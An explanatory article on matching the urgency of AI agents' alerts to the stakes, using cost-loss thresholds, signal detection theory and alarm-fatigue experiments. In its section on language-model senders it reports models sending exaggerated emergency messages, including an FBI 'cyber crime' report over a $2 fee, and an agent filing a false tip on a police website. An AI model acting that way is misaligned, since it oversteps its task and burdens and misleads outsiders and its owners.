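# Matching the urgency of AI agents' alerts to the real stakes

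## What it means for an alert to match the stakes

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks on its own and can use tools such as email, a web browser or a company's internal software. Nobody watches it for most of that time, so it must decide when to involve a person and how urgent to make the request sound. An alert is any signal that calls a person's attention to something. Its urgency matches the stakes when the demand on that person is in proportion to how likely the trouble is, how bad it would be, and how much of the harm prompt action could still prevent.

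Companies can already buy AI agents that watch their servers overnight. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, released an "always-available" one at the end of March. Suppose such an agent notices at three in the morning that the disk under a database is filling faster than usual. It can record this in a log, leave a note for the morning shift, or page the engineer on call, who is asleep. The *Introduction* to Google's handbook on running large computer systems allows monitoring software the same three outputs. An alert means that a person has to act immediately. A ticket means that a person has to act, but a delay of a few days will do no damage. No one needs to read a log entry unless another problem prompts them to. Google uses "alert" only for the first of these, but in the wider sense a ticket is also an alert, with a lower urgency level. The sender uses a label, the wording,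 a sound or the choice of channel to tell the person that there is more time to act.

The right output depends on more than the disk reading. If the disk will be full in four hours and the company's web shop will then stop taking orders, the agent should wake the engineer. If it will be full in nine days, a ticket is enough. If the nightly backup always adds temporary files and deletes them by five, the agent should just log the reading. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a later chapter of the same handbook, warns against alerting anyone merely because "something seems a bit weird", except in narrow security audits. It says engineers should ask of every proposed alert whether the action could wait until morning.

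### Three claims in one signal

An agent that wakes an engineer is claiming that a problem is probably real, that it is serious, and that waiting will make it worse. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A security certificate that will take the whole website down when it expires in three weeks is a real and serious problem, but telling the engineer at three in the morning is no more useful than telling them at nine. A meeting-room display that will lose its connection in ten minutes is a real and urgent problem, but it hardly matters. A broken sensor that reads 90°C in the machine room indicates a problem that would be serious and urgent if it were real.

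Public-warning services have long kept the three claims separate. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a 2010 technical standard for emergency messages, requires a code for each of them:

- Certainty runs from "Observed" through "Likely", which means a probability above about 50%, and "Possible" to "Unlikely".
- Severity runs from "Extreme", an extraordinary threat to life or property, down to "Minor".
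- Urgency, in the narrow sense of time pressure, runs from "Immediate" through "Expected", which calls for action within the hour, and "Future" to "Past", for cases where action is no longer required.

Each scale also has an "Unknown" value. According to the standard, the three codes together distinguish more emphatic messages from less emphatic ones. An official who wants to send an emphatic message must therefore take a position on each scale. A colleague who thinks the flood is certain but still a day away can then dispute the time code but accept the other two. A siren or an email headed "URGENT" combines these claims, so the recipient cannot tell which of them the sender had good grounds for.

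Some recent agents weigh similar considerations before they interrupt anyone. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent that reads its user's notifications, such as a late-night message that the next morning's flight is cancelled. One component filters out irrelevant notifications and turns the rest into structured events, each with a source, a time and an urgency. Another judges whether intervening now is worthwhile, based on factors that include urgency, consequence, supporting evidence and the effort the user would save. The first three correspond closely to the claims about time, severity and reality. The cancelled flight rates highly on all three, since the airline itself sent the message and the seats on other flights may be gone by morning.

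### Calibrated confidence and calibrated urgency

An agent's forecasts are calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often events happen. Of the events it calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. This kind of calibration covers only an alert's claim about probability, not its claims about severity and time. An alert's urgency is calibrated when the demand it places on the person fits all three together.

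A small formula shows how the three combine. Let *p* be the probability that the problem is real, *L*(later) the loss if the person acts only at the next ordinary opportunity, such as the start of the working day, and *L*(now) the loss if the person acts at once. Then

stakes = *p* × (*L*(later) − *L*(now)).

Severity and time pressure both enter through the difference in the brackets, which is the loss that prompt action could prevent. Three invented cases from one night on the servers, with an agent whose probabilities are exactly right, show how far confidence and urgency can diverge:

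- The agent is 95% sure that a price on the website has a typing error, which will cost $20 by morning. The stakes are $19.
- The agent sees a 5% chance that a faulty program is overwriting the only copy of the customer records. The loss by morning would be $200,000, and an engineer could prevent nearly all of it. The stakes are close to $10,000.
- The agent is 99% sure that a disk failed at one o'clock and destroyed $200,000 worth of work beyond recovery. Nobody can do anything about it at three that they could not do at nine, so the stakes of an immediate alert are zero.

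An agent that set the urgency of its alerts by its confidence would wake the engineer for the dead disk and the typing error but leave the customer records until morning, even if its probabilities were accurate.

Calibrated urgency still depends on calibrated confidence. If the danger to the customer records were real once in 2,000 such cases instead of once in 20, the stakes would fall from $10,000 to $100, and a call at three in the morning would be much harder to justify. An outsider can check confidence by keeping a record of forecasts and outcomes. To check urgency, someone must also estimate what the loss would have been, whether the person could have done anything about it, and how disruptive the interruption was, which a hospital and a web shop may reasonably judge differently. A single outcome can't show whether an alert was justified. The agent is right to call about the customer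 records each time, even though the engineer will find nothing wrong in 19 cases out of 20.

Some alerting rules don't let a grave harm make up for a low probability in this way. Under the US rules for warnings to mobile phones, which FindLaw reproduces, an "imminent threat" alert must meet three conditions: action is needed immediately or within the hour, the threat is severe or extreme, and its certainty is "Observed" or "Likely". FEMA, the federal emergency management agency, teaches officials the same conditions. A 5% chance of a catastrophe fails the test however large the catastrophe. Setting a separate minimum for urgency, severity and certainty makes the rule easy to apply and audit, and it makes some sense for a message that goes to every phone in a district. But for an agent that can alert a single engineer, the minimum for certainty would rule out some of the most valuable alerts.

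Designers often start with an agent's confidence in deciding when it should alert people, because the agent can give a number for it. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, has the agent request a human when its confidence in its next step falls below a set level, when the step would have irreversible effects such as deleting a database or transferring funds, or when the agent is stuck in a loop. All three are sensible reasons for escalation, which means handing a decision or problem to a human. But low confidence does not determine how soon the human must respond. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that is building a daily sales report and does not know which time zone defines a business day. The agent can work on other parts of the report until the answer comes, so its question does not call for an alarm, which is an alert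 that demands prompt action.

### Four outcomes

For the claim that the problem is real, a case can end in four ways. In the table, which uses invented figures, the overnight agent reviews 10,000 log entries, 10 of which point to a real problem.

| | The problem is real | There is no problem |
|---|---|---|
| The agent raises an alert | Hit: 9 | False alarm: 100 |
| The agent stays silent | Miss: 1 | Correct silence: 9,890 |

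A false alarm is an alert for a problem that does not exist, and a miss is a real problem that triggers no alert. The base rate is how common real problems are among all the cases the agent watches, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true, here 9 of 109, or about 8%. This agent catches nine in ten problems and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless entries, but eleven of every twelve alerts are still false because harmless entries far outnumber real problems. At a company where problems are ten times as common, the same agent would produce 90 true alerts and 99 false alarms, a positive predictive value of 48%. The positive predictive value therefore depends on where the agent works as well as on the agent itself.

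The agent's threshold is the probability of trouble above which it gives an alert. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and weighing those harms is part of the decision to escalate.

A nuisance alarm, which is technically correct but needs no action, doesn't fit any cell in the table. For example, a hospital monitor may correctly report a brief dip in a patient's blood oxygen that no nurse needs to act on. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* classes this as a non-actionable alarm. The literature review *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* adopts a scheme that rates each alarm on both technical correctness and clinical relevance, and it found that most work on reducing the number of alarms dealt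 only with correctness. The term is broader in industry. *Alarm Management* (2022), a US National Institutes of Health bulletin on building systems, counts as nuisances any notifications that require nothing of the operator, that normal operation sets off, or that repeat rapidly.

The omission matters to an agent's owner because a nuisance alarm counts as a hit. If six of the nine hits in the table needed no action, only 3 of the 109 alerts were useful, but the positive predictive value would still be 8%. An agent could even score 100% on that measure while waking the engineer every night for problems that were real but needed no action.

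### Why both directions of error count

An exaggerated alert takes people's attention immediately and makes them less likely to trust later alerts. Google's handbook calls a page "a quite expensive use of an employee's time" because it interrupts work, an evening at home or sleep, and the company plans for at most two such events in an on-call shift of 8 to 12 hours. According to the handbook, people who receive too many pages begin to second-guess, skim or ignore them, sometimes including a real one. This can lead to alarm fatigue, so exaggeration, too, can result in harm that nobody prevents.

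Understatement directly delays the response, even when the agent reports the problem. If an agent files a ticket about the customer records, or mentions them in the fourth paragraph of a cheerful morning summary, the engineer stays asleep while the damage is done. In emergency medicine, over-triage means rating a case as more urgent than it is, and under-triage means rating it as less urgent.

Designers do not feel equal pressure to avoid missed alerts and false alarms. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* observes that alarm systems across many fields tend to produce too many false positives because their makers want to avoid the consequences of a miss. A miss can lead to an inquiry, while a false alarm usually just annoys people. With an assistant that people can switch off, designers may well feel more pressure to limit alerts, because users notice every needless interruption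 but cannot notice a warning that never came. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls the two failures "intrusion" and "missed-help" and treats both as costly. It adds that hardly anyone has measured how well agents judge when to act on their own.

### What changes when the sender is a language model

Engineers decide in advance what sets off a conventional alarm, what it sounds like and who hears it. A smoke detector, for example, makes the same sound however serious the fire is. When an AI agent sends the alert, the model makes many of these decisions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, wakes its model every 30 minutes by default. It instructs the model to follow a file of standing orders, if there is one, and to reply with a fixed code if nothing "needs attention". The model decides what needs attention unless the owner has specified this in the file.

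The model also chooses an alert's wording, which sets its urgency level. *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business, contains some extreme examples. The models are several generations old, so the examples illustrate a kind of error but don't show how often it occurs now. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared its business closed, saw that the simulation was still charging the $2 daily fee, and wrote to "all departments" under the heading "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination". Later it addressed a report of an "ongoing cyber financial crime" to the FBI. The fee was real, but it was not a crime, it cost only $2 a day, and nothing depended on a fast response. In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku demanded a refund from a supplier for goods that had already arrived. Its deadlines shrank from 30 days to a "1-second notice", an urgency level the model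 had invented itself.

Those messages never left the simulation. An agent with a browser or an email account can reach people who did not ask to hear from it and do not know how reliable it is. Anderson (2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The model had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, but a misjudged warning could have been sent the same way. The tip was marked as spam, and the police learned of it only in October, from the model's maker, Anthropic. Public-warning services plan for such mistakes. In one of the scenarios behind the OASIS standard, officials who discover a false alert send a cancellation that refers directly to it, and any system still delivering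 the original stops. An email that an agent writes to a stranger has no such cancellation mechanism, and the agent's owner may not know that it was sent.

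## Deciding when to raise an alarm and how urgent to make it

An agent should interrupt a person when the stakes are larger than the cost of interrupting. Write *D* for the loss that acting now instead of later would prevent, so that the stakes are *p* × *D*, where *p* is again the probability that the problem is real. The interruption costs *c* whether the problem is real or not. The agent should therefore alert now when

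*p* × *D* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/*D*.

The threshold is *c*/*D*. If a page at three in the morning costs the company $150 in lost sleep and a slow next day, and prompt action would save $1,500, the agent should page at any probability above 10%. If prompt action would save $15,000, the threshold drops to 1%.

Meteorologists call this reasoning the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on weather forecasts, traces back to 1922. A user either pays a cost *C* for protection, for instance against ice on a road, or risks a larger loss *L*, and should pay when the probability of ice exceeds *C*/*L*. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the model to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers run up the hill, each loses an hour's work worth $10, for a total of $60. A wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each, for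 a total of $600. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. The villagers would still do better by coming even if up to nine in ten of his shouts were false, but in the fable they stop coming after two or three false alarms.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for an AI agent that must either carry out its own decision or hand it to a human. If an error is four times as bad as taking up the human's time, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% sure of being right.

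### Estimating the cost and the benefit

*D* depends on when the person would have found out anyway. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) describes a Microsoft system that took this into account when deciding whether to announce incoming email. The system estimated how much harm each hour of delay in reading a message would do, multiplied this by the expected wait until the user next checked the inbox unprompted, and subtracted the harm of interrupting. For someone who checks every ten minutes, an alert saves at most ten minutes, but for someone asleep it may save six hours.

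The cost *c* of interrupting the user also depends on what they are doing. It is higher during a presentation than during idle browsing, so the same message can warrant an alert at one time and not at another. Horvitz and colleagues inferred what the user was probably doing from the calendar, the sounds in the office, and mouse and keyboard use.

An alert's wording also affects how much attention it takes. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for the questions that AI agents put to users. Each question counts as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to another if it was avoidable, for instance because the user had already answered it. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human annotators who saw a difference in effort agreed with the measure 75% of the time. By this measure, a careless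 question can take three times as much attention as a good one, although the owner still has to decide what a unit of attention is worth.

Because *c* and *D* change from case to case, a single confidence threshold will often be wrong. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents weigh the expected gain from each question against the effort it would require of the user. In four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. Zhang and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they adapted the method to customer-service tasks. On a 0-to-100 scale of the burden on users' attention, it scored 30.7, slightly worse than the 29.5 for agents with no limit on questions. Capping the agents at one to three questions cut the burden to 13.7 on average, while their task score fell from 49.4 to 44.7. Both studies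 concern clarifying questions, not alarms, but they suggest that weighing benefit against burden helps only if the agent can estimate both well. Where it can't, a crude limit such as Google's two pages per shift may work better.

### Choosing among four levels

Most agents have options between staying silent and paging someone. The disk that is filling up at three in the morning will be full at seven unless the cause is temporary backup files, and the web shop will then lose $1,000 an hour until an engineer fixes the problem. The agent can write to the log, add a line to the daily summary, send a message that the engineer will see on waking, or page the engineer. For each option, the table adds the cost of the interruption to the expected loss, using invented figures.

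| Level | Cost of interrupting | Engineer fixes it at | Loss if real | Expected total at *p* = 10% | Expected total at *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $0 | 1 p.m., after complaints | $6,000 | $600 | $1,800 |
| Daily summary | $2 | 10 a.m. | $3,000 | $302 | $902 |
| Message | $10 | 8 a.m. | $1,000 | $110 | $310 |
| Page | $150 | before 7 a.m. | $0 | $150 | $150 |

The message is cheapest when *p* is 10%, and the page is cheapest when *p* is 30%. At each level, the agent should move up to the next one when *p* times the additional loss prevented exceeds the additional cost. A summary is better than the log when *p* is above about 0.07% ($2/$3,000), a message is better than the summary above 0.4% ($8/$2,000), and a page is better than the message above 14% ($140/$1,000).

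An agent that compared paging only with silence would set the threshold at 2.5% ($150/$6,000) and wake the engineer for many problems that a message could have handled. *D* has to be the additional loss that a page prevents compared with the next-best level. Time pressure also affects the threshold through *D*. If the disk filled at four instead of seven, the message would arrive after four hours of lost sales, and the threshold for paging would fall from 14% to 3.5%.

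A daily summary disrupts people less than separate alerts because it covers many items in one interruption. Horvitz and colleagues add up the value of all the messages in a bundle and subtract a single penalty for the interruption, which grows with the bundle's complexity. Several items that would not justify a message each can therefore justify one together. They warn that this sum may overstate the value when the messages concern the same matter, such as ten notes about one disk.

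In *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016) work out the multi-level rule for the four colours of British weather warnings. They assign a loss to each combination of warning and weather, which is the loss from taking protective action plus the damage that still occurs. In their hypothetical table for a member of the public, protective action adds 0 at green, 4 at yellow, 12 at amber and 25 at red, while damage from heavy rain adds 100, 48, 22 and 0. If the only possibilities are heavy rain and hardly any, these figures imply issuing yellow when the probability of heavy rain is above about 8%, amber above 31% and red above 59%.

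### Sensitivity and threshold

Whether an agent raises an alert depends on how well it can tell real problems from harmless events and on how much evidence it requires. In signal detection theory, the first is called sensitivity and the second is called the threshold, and the two are measured separately.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the theory with eye pressure, which tends to be higher in people with glaucoma. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so no cut-off avoids all errors. A doctor who lowers the cut-off from 30 to 20 finds more glaucoma but also sends more healthy people for treatment. Only a test whose readings overlap less between healthy and diseased eyes can reduce both errors at once.

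Their example of breast cancer screening illustrates the tradeoff. A radiologist who calls for further examination when the probability of cancer is at least 5% might catch 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly recall 20 of 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might catch 95 of the cancers but recall 50 of the healthy women, even though the radiologist is no better at reading the images.

You can learn little about an agent from its detection rate alone. If an agent caught 90% of faults last month and catches 75% this month, it may have become worse at recognising them, or it may be demanding more evidence. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this point about people who watch for rare events and miss more of them as time passes. False alarms help to separate the two explanations, because they rise when an agent gets worse at recognising faults and fall when it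 demands more evidence. This test doesn't work if there were hardly any false alarms to begin with, because the number can't fall much further.

Swets and colleagues also give a formula for the best threshold, and the rule *p* > *c*/*D* is a special case of it. The formula concerns the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier the evidence would be if the problem were real than if it were not. With a cost *c* for every alert and a saving *D* for every true one, the agent should alert when

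strength of evidence > (harmless cases / real cases) × *c* / (*D* − *c*).

If a page costs $150 and can save $15,000, it is worth sending when *p*, the probability of a real emergency, is above 1%. When 10 in 10,000 events are real emergencies, the evidence must be about ten times as likely in an emergency as otherwise to reach that threshold. When 100 in 10,000 are real, any evidence that points towards an emergency is enough. An agent that moves from a company where emergencies are common to one where they are rare therefore needs stronger evidence before it pages someone, even though the threshold is the same.

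People who never discuss their thresholds can end up with very different ones. Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study from the 1970s in which technicians at 17 bases inspected the same 149 metal specimens for cracks. Some technicians hardly ever reported a crack in sound metal, and others reported one in nearly every sound piece. A reader would have had to know who wrote a "crack found" report to judge what it meant.

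### When real emergencies are rare

Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 events are real emergencies, but that the agent's detector now catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would raise about 9.5 true alerts and 500 false alarms, for a positive predictive value just under 2%. Catching all 10 emergencies would add only half a true alert and leave that value at about 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% instead would leave about 10 false alarms and raise the positive predictive value to about 49%.

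That improvement requires a better detector. If the agent just raised its threshold until it flagged 0.1% of harmless events, it would also miss more emergencies. Under the standard textbook assumption that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless events and one for emergencies, the agent would catch about 58% of emergencies, or roughly six of the ten, and the positive predictive value would be 37%.

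*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in software that detects break-ins to computer networks. Axelsson assumed a small site that records a million entries a day, about 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even if a system caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless entries, about a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false, and Axelsson thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

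Alerts can be worth sending even when their positive predictive value is low. At 2%, a page that costs $150 is still worthwhile if prompt action on a real problem would save more than about $8,000. An agent that applied this rule to each alert separately would page the engineer about 500 times for every 10,000 events. No engineer could answer that many pages, so the calculation must also include how the alerts affect the person who receives them.

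### The machine and the person as one system

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed workplaces such as cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts an operator, who then examines the data and decides what to do. They modelled the monitor and operator as a single detection system in which each receives noisy information that partly overlaps with the other's. Designers usually chose the setting that gave the monitor the best detection and false alarm rates on its own, but in the analysis this setting did not give the best combined performance. Adjusting the monitor to the operator's workload could improve combined performance a great deal.

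The detector from the base-rate example shows how this can happen. Suppose the 10,000 events arrive in one day and the engineer has time to investigate 50 alerts. At the lenient setting, the agent sends about 509 alerts, and the engineer picks 50 at random and finds one emergency. At the strict setting, the agent sends 16, and the engineer investigates them all and finds about six. A test of the agent alone would favour the lenient setting, because it detects 95% of emergencies and the strict setting detects 58%. Buyers of cockpit warning systems have made this kind of mistake. According to Swets and colleagues, they commonly specified a high detection rate and did not mention false alarms.

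False alarms also affect how people respond to later alerts. Let *f* be the expected future loss from one false alarm because the person will respond more slowly or less often for a while. An alert then costs *c* in every case and a further *f* when it is false, so the agent should alert only when

*p* × *D* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, or equivalently when *p* > (*c* + *f*) / (*D* + *f*).

This threshold is higher than *c*/*D* whenever *D* is larger than *c*, the only case in which an alert could be worthwhile. Suppose that one false page makes the engineer 1% less likely to act on real emergencies over the next few months, and that prompt action on those would save $50,000. Then *f* is $500. With a $150 page, the threshold for a $2,000 problem rises from 7.5% to 26%. For the endangered customer records, with $200,000 at stake, it rises from 0.08% to 0.32%. The agent should still raise that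 alert at a probability of 5%, but it should stop paging for many medium-sized problems.

Roulston and Smith build the effect into the cost-loss model by assuming that people follow more warnings when forecasters warn only at high probabilities. For a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, the simple rule gives a threshold of 1%. If people are mildly intolerant of false alarms and all forecast probabilities are about equally common, the best threshold is near 30%. In this model, people follow about 40% of warnings at the 1% threshold and 79% at 30%. Raising the threshold from 1% to 30% cuts expected losses by more than half.

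The benefit is smaller when events are rare and people respond only to near-certain warnings. Roulston and Smith find that adjusting the threshold then saves less than 5%, because forecasters can seldom be that certain about rare events. They also say that the relation between thresholds and compliance is poorly understood, and their curve for it is an assumption. If false alarms weaken later responses, the correction is in the right direction, but its size depends on how strongly real people react to false alarms.

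### Unknown losses, other people's losses and tiny probabilities

The agent often doesn't know *D*. It may see that a file has disappeared without knowing whether the file held a draft menu or the payroll. If it guesses, its alerts can seem more precise than its information justifies.

But every threshold implies a value for *D*, whether or not anyone has stated it. A team that accepts a $150 page at a probability of 10% is treating prompt action as worth at least $1,500. Economou and colleagues call estimating the losses the hardest part of designing a warning system, and they argue that an agency that can't state its losses and submit them to outside scrutiny "is on shaky ground". A rough figure is often enough. Swets and colleagues note that the designer can settle for a ratio, for example that a correct decision about severe weather matters twice as much when the weather comes as when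 it does not. The agent can also work backwards from the price of a page. If it is 60% sure that a problem is real, a $150 page pays off for any *D* above $250, so it only needs to judge whether *D* is likely to exceed that. A wrong guess costs little when *D* is close to the break-even point. The owner can help by telling the agent in advance which systems hold payroll data.

An alert can burden one group and protect another. If customers' medical records leak, the customers bear much of the harm, but it is the company that has to wake its engineer. A company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold for alerts too high. An agent that reports suspicions to outsiders can set it too low, because the recipients have to do the checking, as happened with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

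Economou and colleagues show that the choice of losses can strongly affect which warnings are issued. They drew up one table of losses for the public and another for a forecaster who fears embarrassment. A red warning followed by hardly any rain counts as a loss of 25 for the public, from wasted protection, and 70 for the forecaster, from damaged reputation. When they applied both tables to the same rainfall forecasts for Devon, the public's table led to red warnings for the three highest of eight forecast categories, while the forecaster's table led to none.

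The rule works with anyone's losses, so the remedy is to count the harm to everyone affected and publish the figures so that those people can object. Where recipients can act separately, the sender can also give them the probability and let each apply their own threshold. Roulston and Smith recommend this for weather forecasts, and Economou and colleagues suggest text-message warnings tailored to each user's losses. Sharing the probability doesn't help customers who never receive the alert. Someone still has to decide on their behalf how much their losses count, because the formula doesn't determine that.

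The cost-loss rule has the most trouble with very improbable catastrophes. The University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* lecture notes list a small chance of a catastrophic event among its problems. The rule can still give a sensible answer at tiny probabilities. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that a detector for explosives in luggage, with 95% detection and 5% false positives, would produce five million false alarms for every bomb. If a bomb on an aircraft would cause $2 billion of harm, the expected harm per alarm is about $400, which is more than it costs to open a suitcase.

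A language model, however, can imagine how almost any odd log entry could lead to disaster. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion dollars is an expected loss of $1,000, which is enough to justify paging someone, and the agent can always imagine something worse. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money.

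One reply is that nobody can check such probabilities. An agent that reviews 10,000 events a day would need about 270 years to see a billion of them, so nobody could tell from its record whether its one-in-a-billion estimates should have been one in a trillion. An agent that searches thousands of events for the highest stakes will also tend to pick those whose probability it has most overestimated.

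A stronger reply is that the harm from a false alarm grows with the size of the imagined catastrophe, because paging the engineer for one makes them less likely to respond to a real one of the same size. Suppose that a false page reduces the chance of a proper response by one percentage point, and that a real catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring while this effect lasts. Then *f* is at least *D*/100,000, so the threshold (*c* + *f*)/(*D* + *f*) never falls below about 1 in 100,000. A one-in-a-billion alert fails this test however large the catastrophe, while the 5% danger to the customer records passes easily.

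This reply assumes that the same person may have to respond to comparable dangers later, so it does not apply to a unique catastrophe. Even then, the agent can usually look for more evidence, copy the threatened files or send a message before it pages anyone, and each of these costs far less than $150. A minimum probability for pages is still a reasonable safeguard, but it can be much lower than the 50% that US rules require for warnings to mobile phones. An agent that handles thousands of events a day could set it near 1 in 1,000, a level at which a few months of records can still be enough to check its estimates.

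## How people respond when many alarms are false

The expected future loss from one false alarm, *f*, depends on how recipients react to false alarms. Alarm fatigue means responding more slowly or less often to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. The cry-wolf effect is the part of alarm fatigue that comes from learning that alarms are often false. A nurse who takes ten minutes to reach a beeping monitor may have learned to distrust it, but may also be tired or busy with another patient. Psychologists can isolate the distrust in a laboratory by controlling how many alarms are true. Nearly all of this research concerns conventional alarms, so applying it to AI agents is an inference.

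### Answering alarms in proportion to their reliability

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students with aircraft cockpit alarms during a task that needed constant attention and hand movements. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered a share of alarms roughly equal to the share that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% answered either all the alarms or none.

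Probability matching is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike. If a quarter of them are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, someone who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who matches by answering a random quarter is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). If missing a real problem is much worse than a wasted response, the best strategy is to answer every alarm. When *p*, *c* and *D* are the same for every alarm, either all of them meet the rule *p* > *c*/*D* or none do, so the rule never justifies answering only some.

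### Compliance, reliance and the chance to check

People can depend on an alarm system in two ways. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing while it is silent. An engineer who gets up for every page is complying with the agent, and one who sleeps well because no page has come is relying on it. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed problems should reduce reliance.

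Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested both in four experiments with 256 participants. Each participant ran part of a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers and showed a red light for a suspected fault and a green light otherwise. The participant had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals. The experimenters varied how common faults were to create five groups, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of red lights were true. In every group, the alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Each correct decision earned two points, and each error of either kind lost two.

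In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, those whose alarms were 10% true answered only about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were 70% or 90% true answered almost all. Average response rates at the lower reliabilities resembled probability matching, but individuals differed widely. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. All-or-nothing responses were much more common than in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, possibly because Manzey's participants had practised with feedback and then seen the exact numbers of true and false alarms.

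The second experiment let participants check an alarm by opening an image of the container's temperature, which was always accurate. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the orders. The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Even in the group whose alarms were 90% false, participants checked most alarms, and nobody ignored nine in ten. That group decided correctly on 98% of alarms, compared with 82% in the group whose alarms were 70% true, where people more often acted without checking. But checking left less time for the orders. Participants in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed an average of about 61, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

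In the third experiment, making a check take 14 seconds instead of eight changed little, and only three of 60 participants ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The fourth experiment had a larger effect by adding another task, in which participants opened and closed valves in sequence to replace coolant. Participants now ignored most alarms when only 10% were true, but when 30% were true they still checked more often than they did anything else. Manzey and colleagues conclude that easy checks and a moderate workload can greatly reduce the cry-wolf effect.

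Participants were also more willing to risk acting on a false alarm than ignoring a true one, although the scoring gave them no reason to treat the two errors differently. When 90% of alarms were true, many accepted the 10% risk of reworking a good container. When 10% were true, they seldom accepted a 10% risk of letting a faulty one through, unless they were very busy.

Misses made participants rely less on the system. In the second experiment, participants whose green lights were 98% correct hardly ever checked them, but those whose green lights were 93% correct checked about 40%. With the extra task, participants in the 93% condition checked only about 9%. False alarms had no visible effect on reliance here, although Manzey and colleagues cite other experiments that found one. An agent that occasionally misses a failing disk may therefore lose much of its value even if every page it sends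 is correct, because the engineer will start inspecting the servers by hand.

### Combining detection with response

Suppose that the engineer in the previous section's example, with 10 real emergencies among 10,000 events, cannot check alerts and answers a random share of them equal to the positive predictive value. The expected number of emergencies handled is then

real emergencies × share that the agent catches × positive predictive value.

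The table applies this to five settings of the same detector, again assuming two bell curves of equal width.

| Harmless events flagged | Emergencies flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Emergencies handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 500 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 8.3 | 100 | 8% | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 5.8 | 10 | 37% | 2.1 |
| 0.02% | 4.0 | 2 | 67% | 2.7 |
| 0.002% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 91% | 1.9 |

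The agent that flags only four of the ten emergencies gets more emergencies handled than the one that flags nearly all of them. A stricter setting is not always better, however. In the last row, the engineer trusts the alerts but receives too few.

The first two rows extrapolate beyond the reliabilities tested. Bliss and colleagues did not go below 25% true alarms, and Manzey and colleagues did not go below 10%. Probability matching also fits Manzey's results only roughly. Their participants answered nearly every alarm when 70% were true. In the fourth row, an engineer who did the same would handle almost four emergencies instead of 2.7.

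The ranking changes if the engineer can check alerts and is willing to check them all. At the most lenient setting, the engineer then handles 9.5 emergencies, but checking all 509 alerts at one minute each would take eight and a half hours. Flagging 1% of harmless events lets the engineer handle 8.3 emergencies in under two hours, and flagging 0.1% lets them handle 5.8 in about 16 minutes. The best setting therefore depends on how quickly the engineer can check an alert, and it is often easier for the agent's owner to speed up checking than to improve the detector.

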